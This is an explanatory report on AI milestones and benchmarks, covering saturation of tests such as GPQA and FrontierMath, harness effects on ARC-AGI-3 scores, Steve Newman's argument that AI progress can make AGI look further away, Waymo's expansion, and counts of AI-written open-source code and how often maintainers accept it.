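# AI milestones: proposals for better ones, and why benchmark gains run ahead of economic effects

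## Milestones, benchmarks and two different paradoxes

An AI milestone is an achievement that people specify in advance and then take as a sign of how far artificial intelligence has come. Beating the world chess champion was one for decades, until IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. A more recent proposal is a robot that can walk into a house it has never seen and do the laundry.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. GPQA, a collection of graduate-level science questions, is a typical one. A benchmark score becomes a milestone once somebody names it beforehand. For example, the ARC Prize Foundation set 85% on ARC-AGI-2, the second of its ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, as the mark for a grand prize.

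### What milestones are for

The oldest purpose was to settle whether a machine thinks. Alan Turing opened his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" with that question, but replaced it with a game because "thinking" is hard to define. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. A machine passes what became known as the Turing test if interrogators cannot reliably tell it from the person.

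In *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a 2023 essay on the blog Second Thoughts, the software engineer Steve Newman calls the Turing test a reasonable idea for 1950 that no longer serves its purpose. He argues that whether machines can think has become too complex a question for a single test, and that it is now more urgent to ask when and how AI will affect the world. The test was also easier to pass than it looked. Programs were "passing" it as early as the 1960s, which Newman attributes mainly to unqualified judges.

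Newman gives present-day milestones two purposes. They can gauge progress toward real-world impact, which is his main concern, or they can focus collective effort on a hard problem, as the X Prizes do by paying for a specified achievement. A single benchmark can serve both purposes and give different answers about whether the milestone has been reached. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) offered over $2 million for open-source solutions to ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. As Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*, the best competition entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56% and the $700,000 grand prize for it went unclaimed, although a commercial model had by then scored 100% on the same benchmark. Unlike commercial models, competition entries have to run offline under tight limits on computing power.

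Indicators of progress also differ in timing. A lagging indicator changes after the effect one wants to anticipate. Newman's example is the displacement of workers in a particular job, because regulation and ordinary friction can delay the use of AI even where it can do the work. A leading indicator changes before the effect. Newman expected AI systems to do well in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, before they produced new theorems, so a strong Putnam result would have been an early warning. Leading indicators are more useful to anyone trying to prepare, but they depend on a theory that has to be argued for, in this case that skill at competition problems carries over to research.

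Many people see the other milestones as steps toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* collects several ways to define it. One is the "coffee test", often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed six levels in 2023, from "No AI" to "Superhuman", but did not specify which tasks should decide the level. ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, defines AGI as a system that could learn every skill people can, with no more experience than they need.

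The same machine can do well by one of these definitions and badly by another. A system that did most office work could come close to OpenAI's definition and still fail the coffee test. One that learned new games as fast as a person would go some way toward meeting ARC Prize's definition, even if it made no money. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that common definitions stopped including physical abilities once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. In at least one respect, then, the definitions have become easier to meet.

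### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to its maximum that it no longer separates them. GPQA has reached that point. The September 2026 launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists six models from three companies on GPQA Diamond, the most select part of the set, and all six score between 92.6% and 96.0%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash trails GPT-6 Astra there by only 0.7 points, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where models carry out tasks through a computer's command line, Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 19.1% and GPT-6 Astra scores 57.9%.

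In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI uses GPQA to illustrate a wider problem. Reasoning benchmarks typically consisted of text-only tasks that expert humans could do in several hours, with answers that were easy to grade. They were cheap to build and run because any language model can take text as input, a program can mark short answers, and a few experts can write and check the questions. But they test only the kind of work at which current models are strongest, and by May 2026 Epoch AI judged many such benchmarks in science, mathematics and coding to be saturated.

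It advises giving up at least one ingredient and accepting the extra time and money. Epoch AI's staff tried a task that used pictures. They laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave AI systems the manual and asked at which step each part was first used. Top models scored around 40%, while people seem to manage the task in well under half an hour, though the staff had no strong human baseline. Another option is to accept answers that only people can judge. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, the official judges marked AI solutions by the criteria they applied to the contestants. A third option is to set problems that no human has solved but whose solutions a program can check.

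It is unclear how long such changes keep a benchmark useful. Epoch AI named the ARC-AGI series as arguably one of the visual benchmarks on which models still had room to improve. Within four months, a model had scored 99.9% on the newest benchmark in the series, under one of two test setups.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's own benchmark, followed the classic recipe with extremely hard mathematics problems. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part. An earlier model, GPT-5.4 Pro, had reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The two scores are not directly comparable, because Epoch AI has since replaced the first version of the problem set, which contained some mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a correction to one faulty problem statement, after which only two of the models that Epoch AI reran could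 solve the problem.

OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and had exclusive access to 28 of the 48 problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions, which could have given its models an advantage. However, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems that Epoch AI had held back, solving 55% of them compared with 25% of those OpenAI could see. This is only weak evidence against an advantage because there are so few problems.

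Small differences in a company's table deserve less trust than large ones. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, and some of its figures changed after publication. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the FrontierMath score for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI's explanation was that most evaluations have a few percentage points of noise. The main result still holds, since the strongest model has almost nothing left to gain on Tier 4.

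Scores on other benchmarks still have room to rise. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad collection of difficult academic questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% with tools and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. The two models rank in the opposite order on FrontierMath, so even academic tests don't produce a single ranking.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the test setup

The fastest benchmark gain of 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released on March 25. Its turn-based games come with no instructions, rules or stated goals, so the player has to explore to work out the goal and then achieve it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at the launch that people had solved all 135 environments and that every frontier model tested scored below 1%. By November 17, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%.

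That figure depends partly on the harness, the software around the model that determines which tools it can use and what it remembers from one request to the next. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so that the model can build on earlier work. The table compares results from the two. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, come from OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* and are for the public set of games, while GPT-6 Astra's are for games that ARC Prize does not publish.

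| Model | Standard harness | With reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the Standard harness at 81.2%, according to Faisal. The setup can matter more than the model's reasoning effort. With its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points above its best result on the Standard harness.

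Both the model and the harness, the software around it, improved GPT-6 Astra's score, although a headline in The Next Web attributes the score to the harness. The outlet is right that the most widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed the two setups. With the Standard harness, they scored 62.7% and 7.8%. The Next Web also reports that Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% without a harness built by Nvidia, cleared every level with it. But GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% when OpenAI gave it preserved reasoning and condensed conversations, as it had for Astra's 99.9%. Those two scores come from different games, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of some 60 points.

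The Standard harness is the fairer basis for comparing companies, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter figure is probably the closer guide to real-world impact, since OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex.

The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so the percentages also aren't the share of games solved. ARC Prize set the baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking, for each level, the median number of actions among those who completed it. People who gave up don't count toward the median, which makes the baseline demanding. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. In the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI systems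 to keep needing more exploration than people, even when they succeeded.

ARC Prize nonetheless declined to call the model AGI. The games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, and the foundation had said at launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI had arrived. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

### The two paradoxes

Discussions of AI progress attach the word "paradox" to two separate claims.

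Newman's progress paradox is his claim that progress on some problems raises the estimate of how much work remains, so the goal can look further away after an advance than it did before.

The other claim, the benchmark-economy gap, is that AI systems' scores at or near the top of demanding benchmarks seem inconsistent with their measured effects on output, productivity and jobs, which remain modest.

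Either claim could be true without the other. If national productivity suddenly jumped, the gap between benchmarks and the economy would close, but researchers might still keep finding abilities that AI lacked and that nobody had thought to list. Or researchers might list every missing ability and build AI that had them all, and firms might still take a decade to reorganise around it.

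## Why progress can make the goal look further away

In 2023, Steve Newman was trying to estimate when AGI would arrive, and he expected the answer to be decades. Yet AI systems kept doing things that people had just predicted would take a long time, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had speculated that human-level AI could be two or three years away. In *The AI Progress Paradox*, published that year, Newman tried to explain how progress could be so fast and the goal still so distant.

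His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some problems show their full size only as people solve parts of them, and building AGI is such a problem.
2. An impressive result on one part of the problem often fails to carry over to the rest.
3. A run of successes may lie within one kind of task, in which case it is really the same success several times over.
4. Dates that people extrapolate from current successes therefore tend to be too early.

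The first premise can push back a project's forecast finish date. Suppose a team thinks a project consists of 100 units of work and finishes 20 in the first year. With 80 left, it expects to need four more years. But if it also discovers 18 extra units that year, 98 remain, and at the same speed the project needs almost five more years. If it discovers 25, 105 remain, which is more than at the start. Newman's description of the finish line receding "almost as quickly as our motion toward it" fits the 18-unit case.

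The calculation holds only if the team made no allowance for surprises, and some forecasters do make one. Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, debated AGI dates in 2023 on the forum LessWrong with Newman, who posts there as snewman. Kokotajlo said he could easily see AGI happening in 2025, but gave 2027 as his median because things usually take longer than he expects. Newman doubted that this allowance was enough, citing Hofstadter's law, the joke that a task always takes longer than expected, even after one allows for Hofstadter's law.

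The calculation also holds the speed of work constant. Many people who expect AGI soon think that AI will speed up its own development, in which case a growing list of problems need not mean a later date. In response, Newman raised the possibility that this feedback loop would level off, with each generation of AI improving less on the one before.

### Chess, exams and cancer

In the early days of computing, people assumed that a machine would have to master thinking before it could play chess, because the only known chess players were human. Programmers then built decent chess programs that searched through possible moves, a method that had very little to do with general intelligence. Newman argues that nobody could clearly distinguish playing chess from general intelligence until these programs existed.

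He thought the same had happened with exams. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, did well on the bar exam and on the Advanced Placement biology exam for American school students. He wrote that five years earlier, almost anyone would have said a top mark in that biology exam required substantial reasoning. He concluded that shallow reasoning and an enormous store of knowledge were enough.

The exam results alone don't establish that, because GPT-4 might have been reasoning well. Another Newman essay, *Process vs. Product* (2023), gives better evidence, reporting that GPT-4 failed to multiply 3523 by 5573 in ten attempts. A schoolchild who knows long multiplication can do this with pencil and paper.

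The exams also illustrate his third premise. Like summarising a document or recognising handwriting, they need no knowledge of a particular workplace, so an employer could give them to a new hire in the first five minutes. They also consist of short pieces that a qualified person could do in one pass. Newman compared a model that does well on many such tasks to a tennis player who wins all four major tournaments but whom nobody would expect to win the Tour de France.

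His own youth is another example. He won two silver medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad while at school and had been programming for nearly ten years, but he recalled that he would have been little use to an engineering team. He had no idea how to plan a project, organise a large codebase or interpret badly written requirements.

Cancer illustrates the first premise. Researchers first needed drugs that could attack cancer cells. They then found that a drug that worked for one patient did not work for another, and learned that cancer is many diseases. Later problems included getting drugs inside solid tumours and stopping tumours from mutating to evade them. Newman notes that cancer was still the second most common cause of death in the United States, despite treatments that would have seemed miraculous in the 1970s. That ranking is a poor measure of the remaining work, because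 it also depends on how many people die of other causes. The discovery that there were many diseases to cure supports the premise better, because it made the original goal larger.

### Self-driving cars in 2023 and 2026

Newman's most detailed example is driving. In 2007 the US defence research agency DARPA held its Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless vehicles, and the promising results started a multi-billion-dollar race to build a commercial service. Sixteen years later, Waymo and Cruise cars had covered millions of miles without a driver, but he judged that the technology was still not ready for general use.

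He argued that engineers have to discover the difficulties in order. A car has to stay in its lane before it can go out on the road and encounter windblown rubbish, and it has to deal with rubbish before it can cover enough miles to come across fire crews at work. He knew of nobody who had foreseen that people would disable the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. One Cruise car drove into a construction area and stopped in wet concrete.

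The situation in late 2026 is very different. In July, Waymo (2026) said that anyone could hail one of its driverless cars in more than ten cities. Waymo says that by mid-October it had also opened its service to everyone in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. The company gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 in March 2026, as Oh reports in *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* puts the figure for April 2025 at 250,000, so weekly rides grew fivefold in eleven months and then doubled in the next eleven. In February 2026 the company's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said it was on track for more than a million rides a week by the end of the year.

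Waymo's safety analysis covers 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, up to the end of June 2026. Waymo estimates that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 841, which implies roughly 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. It also estimates a 95% reduction in crashes that caused serious injury or death. The company has an interest in a good result, and its estimate depends on how it calculates the human benchmark, but a difference of that size is unlikely to be chance.

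Waymo's service still has limits. It covers 24 square miles in Las Vegas, and in August the company had not yet begun fully driverless tests on Dallas freeways. The company hopes to carry its first riders in Toronto in 2028.

Newman was right that unforeseen situations had delayed self-driving cars, but the delay did not last much longer. Waymo also made the problem smaller by choosing where its cars would operate. Anyone who extrapolated from the disappointments between 2007 and 2023 would have been too pessimistic about the next three years. Like early successes, a long delay can mislead a forecaster, because a service may spread quickly once it can handle enough of the difficult cases.

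### Moved goalposts

People who doubt that AI is near human level have often changed their minds about what would count as proof. Supporters of AI call this moving the goalposts and suspect the doubters do it to avoid conceding.

Newman's more charitable explanation is that researchers find out how a problem differs from general intelligence by solving it, and only then can they see that the original goal was incomplete. He wrote that GPT-4 had forced people, himself included, to move the goalposts "yet again".

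*AGI is Here* (2026), a forum post, takes the opposite view. It argues that AGI has arrived by the standards its author would have given in 2018, before the release of GPT-2, which included the ability to think, plan and achieve goals. The post dates from a little over two weeks after February 5, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3.

The complaint has some force, because a critic who adds a new requirement after each advance can never be wrong. But the author was reconstructing in 2026 what they would "probably" have said in 2018. The standards are also so broad that people could disagree about whether a 2023 model had already met them. An accusation of moving the goalposts is fair only if the standard was written down beforehand, with a clear test.

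Critics' motives can't explain every case, either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the GPT-5 press briefing in August 2025 that AGI would arrive when AI systems could learn continuously. Newman remarked in *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025) that he had never heard Altman point to that gap before. Altman is not a sceptic trying to avoid conceding, although he may have had commercial reasons for saying so.

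It also matters whether people treated an achievement as a definition of intelligence or as evidence for it. Somebody who defined AGI as passing the bar exam ought to admit that GPT-4 met the definition. But somebody who thought only a generally capable machine could pass has learned that this belief was false, and can reasonably look for a better test.

### The gaps Newman identified in 2023

In 2023 Newman believed that language models lacked four things AGI would need: long-term memory, iterative exploration, insight and robust reasoning. He wrote this down at the time, so readers can check how well his view has held up.

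*Process vs. Product* attributes the lack of exploration to the training data. Developers train a language model by repeatedly making it predict the next word of a text and adjusting it toward the right answer. Nearly all the texts are finished products. The training data probably included the Sherlock Holmes stories, but nothing about how Arthur Conan Doyle devised the plots. It included working code, but not the debugging.

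Newman thought developers could fill this gap by recording people at work, or by letting a model attempt a task many times and reinforcing the better attempts. DeepMind used trial and error to train AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players at the board game Go. But trial and error requires a way to score each attempt, which is much easier for a game of Go than for a novel. Newman suspected that developers might have to solve the problem separately for each skill.

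He also said he might be wrong, for example if language models became powerful enough to talk themselves through a complex task step by step. He was "fairly skeptical" of this, but something close to it began in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1, the first of the "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

By late 2026, the exploration gap has largely closed in programming and in games with fixed rules. The evidence for games is the ARC-AGI-3 results, since a player can solve the ARC-AGI-3 games only by exploring. In programming, AI agents rewrote curl, a widely used data transfer tool, in a little over three weeks, converting 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust.

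Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, responded that his team had fixed a little over 200 bugs in the original in those same weeks, and that none of the rewrites had those fixes (quoted in Willison, 2026). He asked whether the rewrites would keep up. The agents did far more than the single-pass tasks of 2023, but they had an existing program to work from, and maintaining a program for years is a harder test.

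Newman's most specific prediction, made on LessWrong, was that by 2027 AI was unlikely to do well, in practical use, at software projects that take a skilled person a week. He expected workarounds for missing memory and exploration to be too rigid. Kokotajlo thought they might be good enough after a few years of experiment, and expected significant progress within one to three years. Kokotajlo has turned out to be closer, since the evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that the best public models could complete tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, with a 50% success rate. That is short of a working week, and Newman had suggested a success rate of 80% for a possible bet, but the remaining gap is small compared with the gap in 2023.

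The memory gap has narrowed mainly through the kind of workaround that Newman distrusted, such as the harness that preserves a model's reasoning on ARC-AGI-3. Models can now remember enough for a long task if the software around them is well designed. It is much less clear that they can learn a job over several months, as an employee does.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this problem in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He described AI companies training models in skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel, and argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job. The training resembles the skill-by-skill effort that Newman had expected.

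Insight is harder to assess. In August 2025 Newman observed that AI systems were solving FrontierMath problems mostly "the wrong way", by relying on an obscure theorem or a long brute-force calculation. He suspected that solving them with insight was still a long way off, but admitted that this might be wishful thinking. AI systems have since proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades, so it is no longer plausible that they lack mathematical insight altogether. Those proofs don't show whether AI systems have good judgement in fields where answers can't be proved.

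AI reasoning has improved enormously since GPT-4 failed at long multiplication, as the latest FrontierMath scores show, but reliability has improved less clearly. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *My AI Opinions* (June 2026) that AI was in a sense already "smart" enough for most knowledge work, but was still confused, poor at acting on its own initiative, short on situational awareness and prone to making things up.

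### How Newman's view changed

In *Are we on the brink of AGI?*, Newman (2025) no longer treated a timeline of decades as the only possibility. He described a slow path, on which AI would improve gradually through 2035 without transforming the world, and a fast path that could lead to AGI by 2028. The fast path required several major technical breakthroughs and AI that could handle tasks that don't come with everything needed to solve them.

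By August 2025 he was less sure what the obstacle was. He wrote, "Current AIs aren't AGI. But I don't know why." He still mentioned memory and continuous learning, and possibly judgement and insight, but called all of these debatable. He compared AI to the computer graphics he used to see at an annual conference. Each year's images looked realistic until the next year's included something he had not noticed was missing, such as the natural movement of hair.

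He emphasized sample efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. A teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, he noted, while Waymo was still working up to highways and snow after its vehicles had logged millions of hours. One reader replied that a human really takes about fifteen years to learn to drive. The objection is fair, because a teenager already knows a great deal about objects, people and roads. Even so, fifteen years is only about 130,000 hours, including sleep, which is far less than Waymo's vehicles had logged.

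Later results have weakened one of Newman's arguments in that essay. Some people claimed that language models could learn new ideas quickly from a few examples in a prompt. Newman replied that if so, models should be able to handle ARC-AGI puzzles, but they still struggled with ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. Models have since mastered ARC-AGI-3. By his own test, they are better at learning within a task than he thought, although he could still argue that they don't retain what they learn.

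He has also become a heavy user of AI. In 2026 he appeared on The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *Vibe-Coding an Attention Firewall, w/ Steve Newman, creator of The Curve*, to discuss software he was building for himself with coding agents.

### Whether the argument can be refuted

Parts of Newman's argument fit any outcome. If AI passes a test, Newman can reply that the test required less than people thought, and if AI fails, that the goal is still distant. The claim that people come to understand some problems only gradually is also hard to refute, because a single example, such as cancer, makes it true.

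The claim that AGI is one of these problems is easier to test. If it is correct, people should keep discovering requirements that were not on earlier lists. Newman's 2023 list of missing abilities was memory, exploration and optimisation, solving puzzles, judgement and taste, clarity of thought, and theory of mind (working out what others are thinking). By 2025 he was writing about continuous learning and sample efficiency instead of puzzles and exploration.

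Continuous learning overlaps heavily with long-term memory, and Newman had already noted in 2023 that people need far less training data than neural networks do. Much of the work that seemed newly discovered was therefore work he had already identified and later described more precisely, so it supports the paradox less than it first appears to. If later lists only get shorter, the case for treating AGI as a gradually revealed problem will weaken further.

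Newman wrote that estimates extrapolated from current abilities are "always likely to be optimistic", meaning too early. This can be checked, because if it is true, forecasters who learn from experience should mostly be pushing their dates back. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and publishes on AI risk, describes a less regular pattern, in which expected dates moved closer after the first reasoning models, further away in the second half of 2025 and closer again in early 2026.

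The programmer Andrej Karpathy is an extreme case of how quickly opinion can swing. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* recounts that in October 2025 he said AI agents would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Such swings don't reveal when AGI will arrive, but they are hard to reconcile with a bias that always runs in the same direction.

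The two or three years in Amodei's 2023 remark have passed, and whether he was too early depends on how human-level AI is defined. ARC Prize declined to call GPT-6 Astra AGI, while *AGI is Here* applied the term to much weaker models.

Even if Newman's premises are all true, they imply only that extrapolated dates are too early, not by how much. An error of two years would fit them as well as an error of thirty. His expectation of "decades" rested on a separate judgement that memory and exploration would be very hard to add to language models. That judgement now looks too pessimistic, at least for programming. Newman did warn that AI could master particular tasks unexpectedly quickly, because they often turn out not to need full AGI.

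## Steve Newman's real-world milestones and how they stand

Newman's view of AGI depended on which abilities AI still lacked. In *Toward Better AI Milestones*, his 2023 essay on Second Thoughts, he proposed nine achievements that would help people notice when AI acquired them. He thought a good milestone should meet four criteria:

1. It is clearly defined, and people can easily check whether AI has reached it.
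2. Reaching it indicates a real impact on the economy and society.
3. It tests the ability of interest directly, instead of something easier to evaluate.
4. It has no degenerate solutions, which satisfy the wording but defeat the purpose.

The first criterion is in tension with the next two. Two experienced lawyers can disagree about whether a third gave a client good advice, and there is no mark scheme to settle the question, as there is for an exam.

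### Proxy tests and degenerate solutions

A proxy test is an easily scored stand-in for the ability people care about, as the bar exam is for practising law. The exam works fairly well for people, because someone who can pass it can usually also remember a client's circumstances from one week to the next, but GPT-4 passed it without any such memory.

Newman argued that whatever makes a proxy easy to score also makes it easy for AI. A chessboard is a tiny closed world, and a bar exam question refers only to information in the exam booklet. So he chose real tasks with economic consequences as his milestones. He noted that AI had often beaten expectations on artificial problems, while self-driving cars had consistently fallen short of expectations. Waymo's expansion has since weakened that contrast.

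A milestone can also have degenerate solutions, which meet its wording without the abilities it was meant to test. For example, a program called Racter would have met the milestone of "first published work of fiction by an AI" in 1984 with *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 120-page collection of stories, poems and imagined conversations. One passage begins, "Happily and sloppily a skipping jackal watches an aloof crow." Racter was a simple program with none of the intellectual strengths that authors normally need. Newman calls the book little more than a stunt and doubts that anyone would have published it if a person had written it.

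A single fluke can satisfy any milestone of the form "an AI does X for the first time". Newman added exclusions to guard against this. For example, a new theorem does not count if a journal accepts it only because an AI wrote it. But somebody then has to decide why the journal accepted it, so a milestone that is harder to cheat may also be harder to evaluate.

### Self-polluting milestones

Newman's first proposal was to measure how many open-source software issues AI could resolve. An issue is an entry in a project's public list of bugs and requested improvements. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models, had 1,654 open issues when he wrote. Some issues are as small as a typo in an error message, and others would take an expert several years. He liked this measure because it was clear and useful and had a sliding scale.

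However, he also noticed that AI would change the list of open issues. Suppose a group of projects has 1,000 open issues and the best AI system can fix 300 of them, so it scores 30%. People then use it to fix those 300, and the projects close them. It can't fix any of the remaining 700, so its score drops to zero even though it is as capable as before.

A better system might then fix 140 of the remaining 700. It would score 20% until the projects closed those issues, and then zero again. Together the two systems would have fixed 440 of the original 1,000. The score therefore measures only how much AI has improved since people last used it to clear the list.

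New issues reduce the effect but do not remove it. If 100 more arrive after the first clearance and the first system can fix 30 of them, it scores 30 out of 800, or just under 4%.

Newman called such milestones self-polluting. His proposed milestones for jobs on freelance marketplaces and for AI displacing workers in a particular job have the same problem, because job descriptions shift toward whatever AI can't yet do.

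David Glazer, who commented on drafts of the essay, suggested instead measuring the share of closed issues that AI had fixed without human help. If people fixed 200 issues while AI fixed its 300, AI's share would be 60%, even if no open issues remained.

This corrects the main flaw, but the share now depends on how much people do as well as on AI. If people had fixed 700 issues in the same period, AI's share would have been 30%, even though AI had done the same amount of work. Fixing a typo also counts as much as a month's work. Nobody can use the measure to test a new system on the day of its release. Newman described it as a noisy trailing indicator of the combined effect of widely available AI tools.

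### Counting what AI has contributed

Several organisations and researchers have since made similar counts, but of changes to code instead of closed issues. A commit is a recorded change, and a pull request is a proposal to add changes to a project. The project's maintainers, the people who run it, can merge or reject a pull request.

Nesbitt (2026), in *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages*, searched for explicit markers of AI involvement in the commits of 5,682 projects that much other software depends on. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) covers pull requests in a million repositories it treats as critical. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) is the annual report of the largest code-hosting site, and EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) gives GitHub's figures for pull requests that began with an AI agent's draft.

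| What was counted | Source | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits by an autonomous agent | Nesbitt | 0.40% (August 2025) | 0.41% (July 2026) |
| Commits with declared AI assistance | Nesbitt | 0.08% (August 2025) | 4.92% (July 2026) |
| Pull requests with an agent as co-author | AI World | 2% (October 2025) | 10% (May 2026) |
| Pull requests begun by an agent | EconoTimes | 17% (March 2026) | over 40% (September 2026) |

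The first row is the closest to Glazer's measure, since he wanted to count only what AI did without human assistance. That row has hardly changed, but the series is noisy. It peaked at 1.33% during the year, and individual projects used agents in short bursts. One Microsoft project had 275 agent commits in February and 28 in March.

The first two rows are also less distinct than they look. A programmer who types one sentence, glances at the result and commits it falls in the second row, just like one who spends a day working with the model.

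None of these counts reliably detects undeclared AI use. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that contributors had disclosed using AI in only 14% of the pull requests that maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI output. These contributors may be unusually secretive, but the true share of AI-assisted work is probably well above the declared share.

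The choice of projects can matter even more. RedMonk, a software industry analysis firm, found declared AI involvement in under 1% of commits to fifteen large projects in the first half of 2026. Nesbitt found 4.13% in his sample over the same months. When he applied all his detection methods to RedMonk's fifteen projects, he found only 1.05%, so most of the difference came from which projects were sampled.

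AI World observed that human-authored contributions fell for two months in a row from March 2026. A fall like this raises AI's share by shrinking the total, even if AI does no more than before.

### Whether maintainers accept the fixes

Newman had considered another fix, freezing a set of issues as a permanent benchmark. He thought it impractical because the maintainers who would have to judge the solutions can't be kept the same, and the solutions might leak into the training data of later models.

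Both problems appeared in SWE-bench, which researchers built from 2,294 GitHub issues. It replaces the maintainers with hidden tests that a fix has to pass. In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of 500 of these issues, and the industry adopted it as a standard measure. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that it had abandoned the benchmark because of leaked solutions and flawed tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tests can reject a different solution that works, because programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change.

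Tests can also pass code that a maintainer would reject. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR scored models relative to that figure, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%.

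Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. They objected to the code style of some fixes, but others broke something else or did not solve the problem. METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what the models can do, because they had only one attempt and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments. The newest model in the experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

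More recent models still fall well short of a demanding version of the maintainers' standard. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task turning work from their own projects into tests and writing criteria for whether they would merge the result. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%.

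Graders give partial credit on a list of criteria, but a solution that fails an essential one gets zero, so these scores are not acceptance rates. The standard is also probably stricter than the projects' own, because in 80% of the tasks the reference answer differs from the change the project adopted.

Maintainers accept AI's work much more often in everyday use. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports on a study in which maintainers merged about 80% of agents' pull requests. Many of these came from people using agents on their own projects, who tend to accept work they asked for.

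A merge doesn't prove that anyone read the code carefully, either. In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests that AI had co-written for developers who did not own the project. About 80% were merged without any explicit review.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that 4.5% of merged pull requests written by AI agents needed a fix within 30 days, counting only fixes the researchers could verify. The odds of needing one were 1.62 times those for human-written pull requests in the same projects. The agent that wrote the original code also wrote about 70% of the fixes.

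*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found large differences between agents in data from December 2024 to July 2025. Projects reversed changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as changes by people. On this evidence, the code that maintainers accept from agents is mostly usable, and some agents do at least as well as human contributors.

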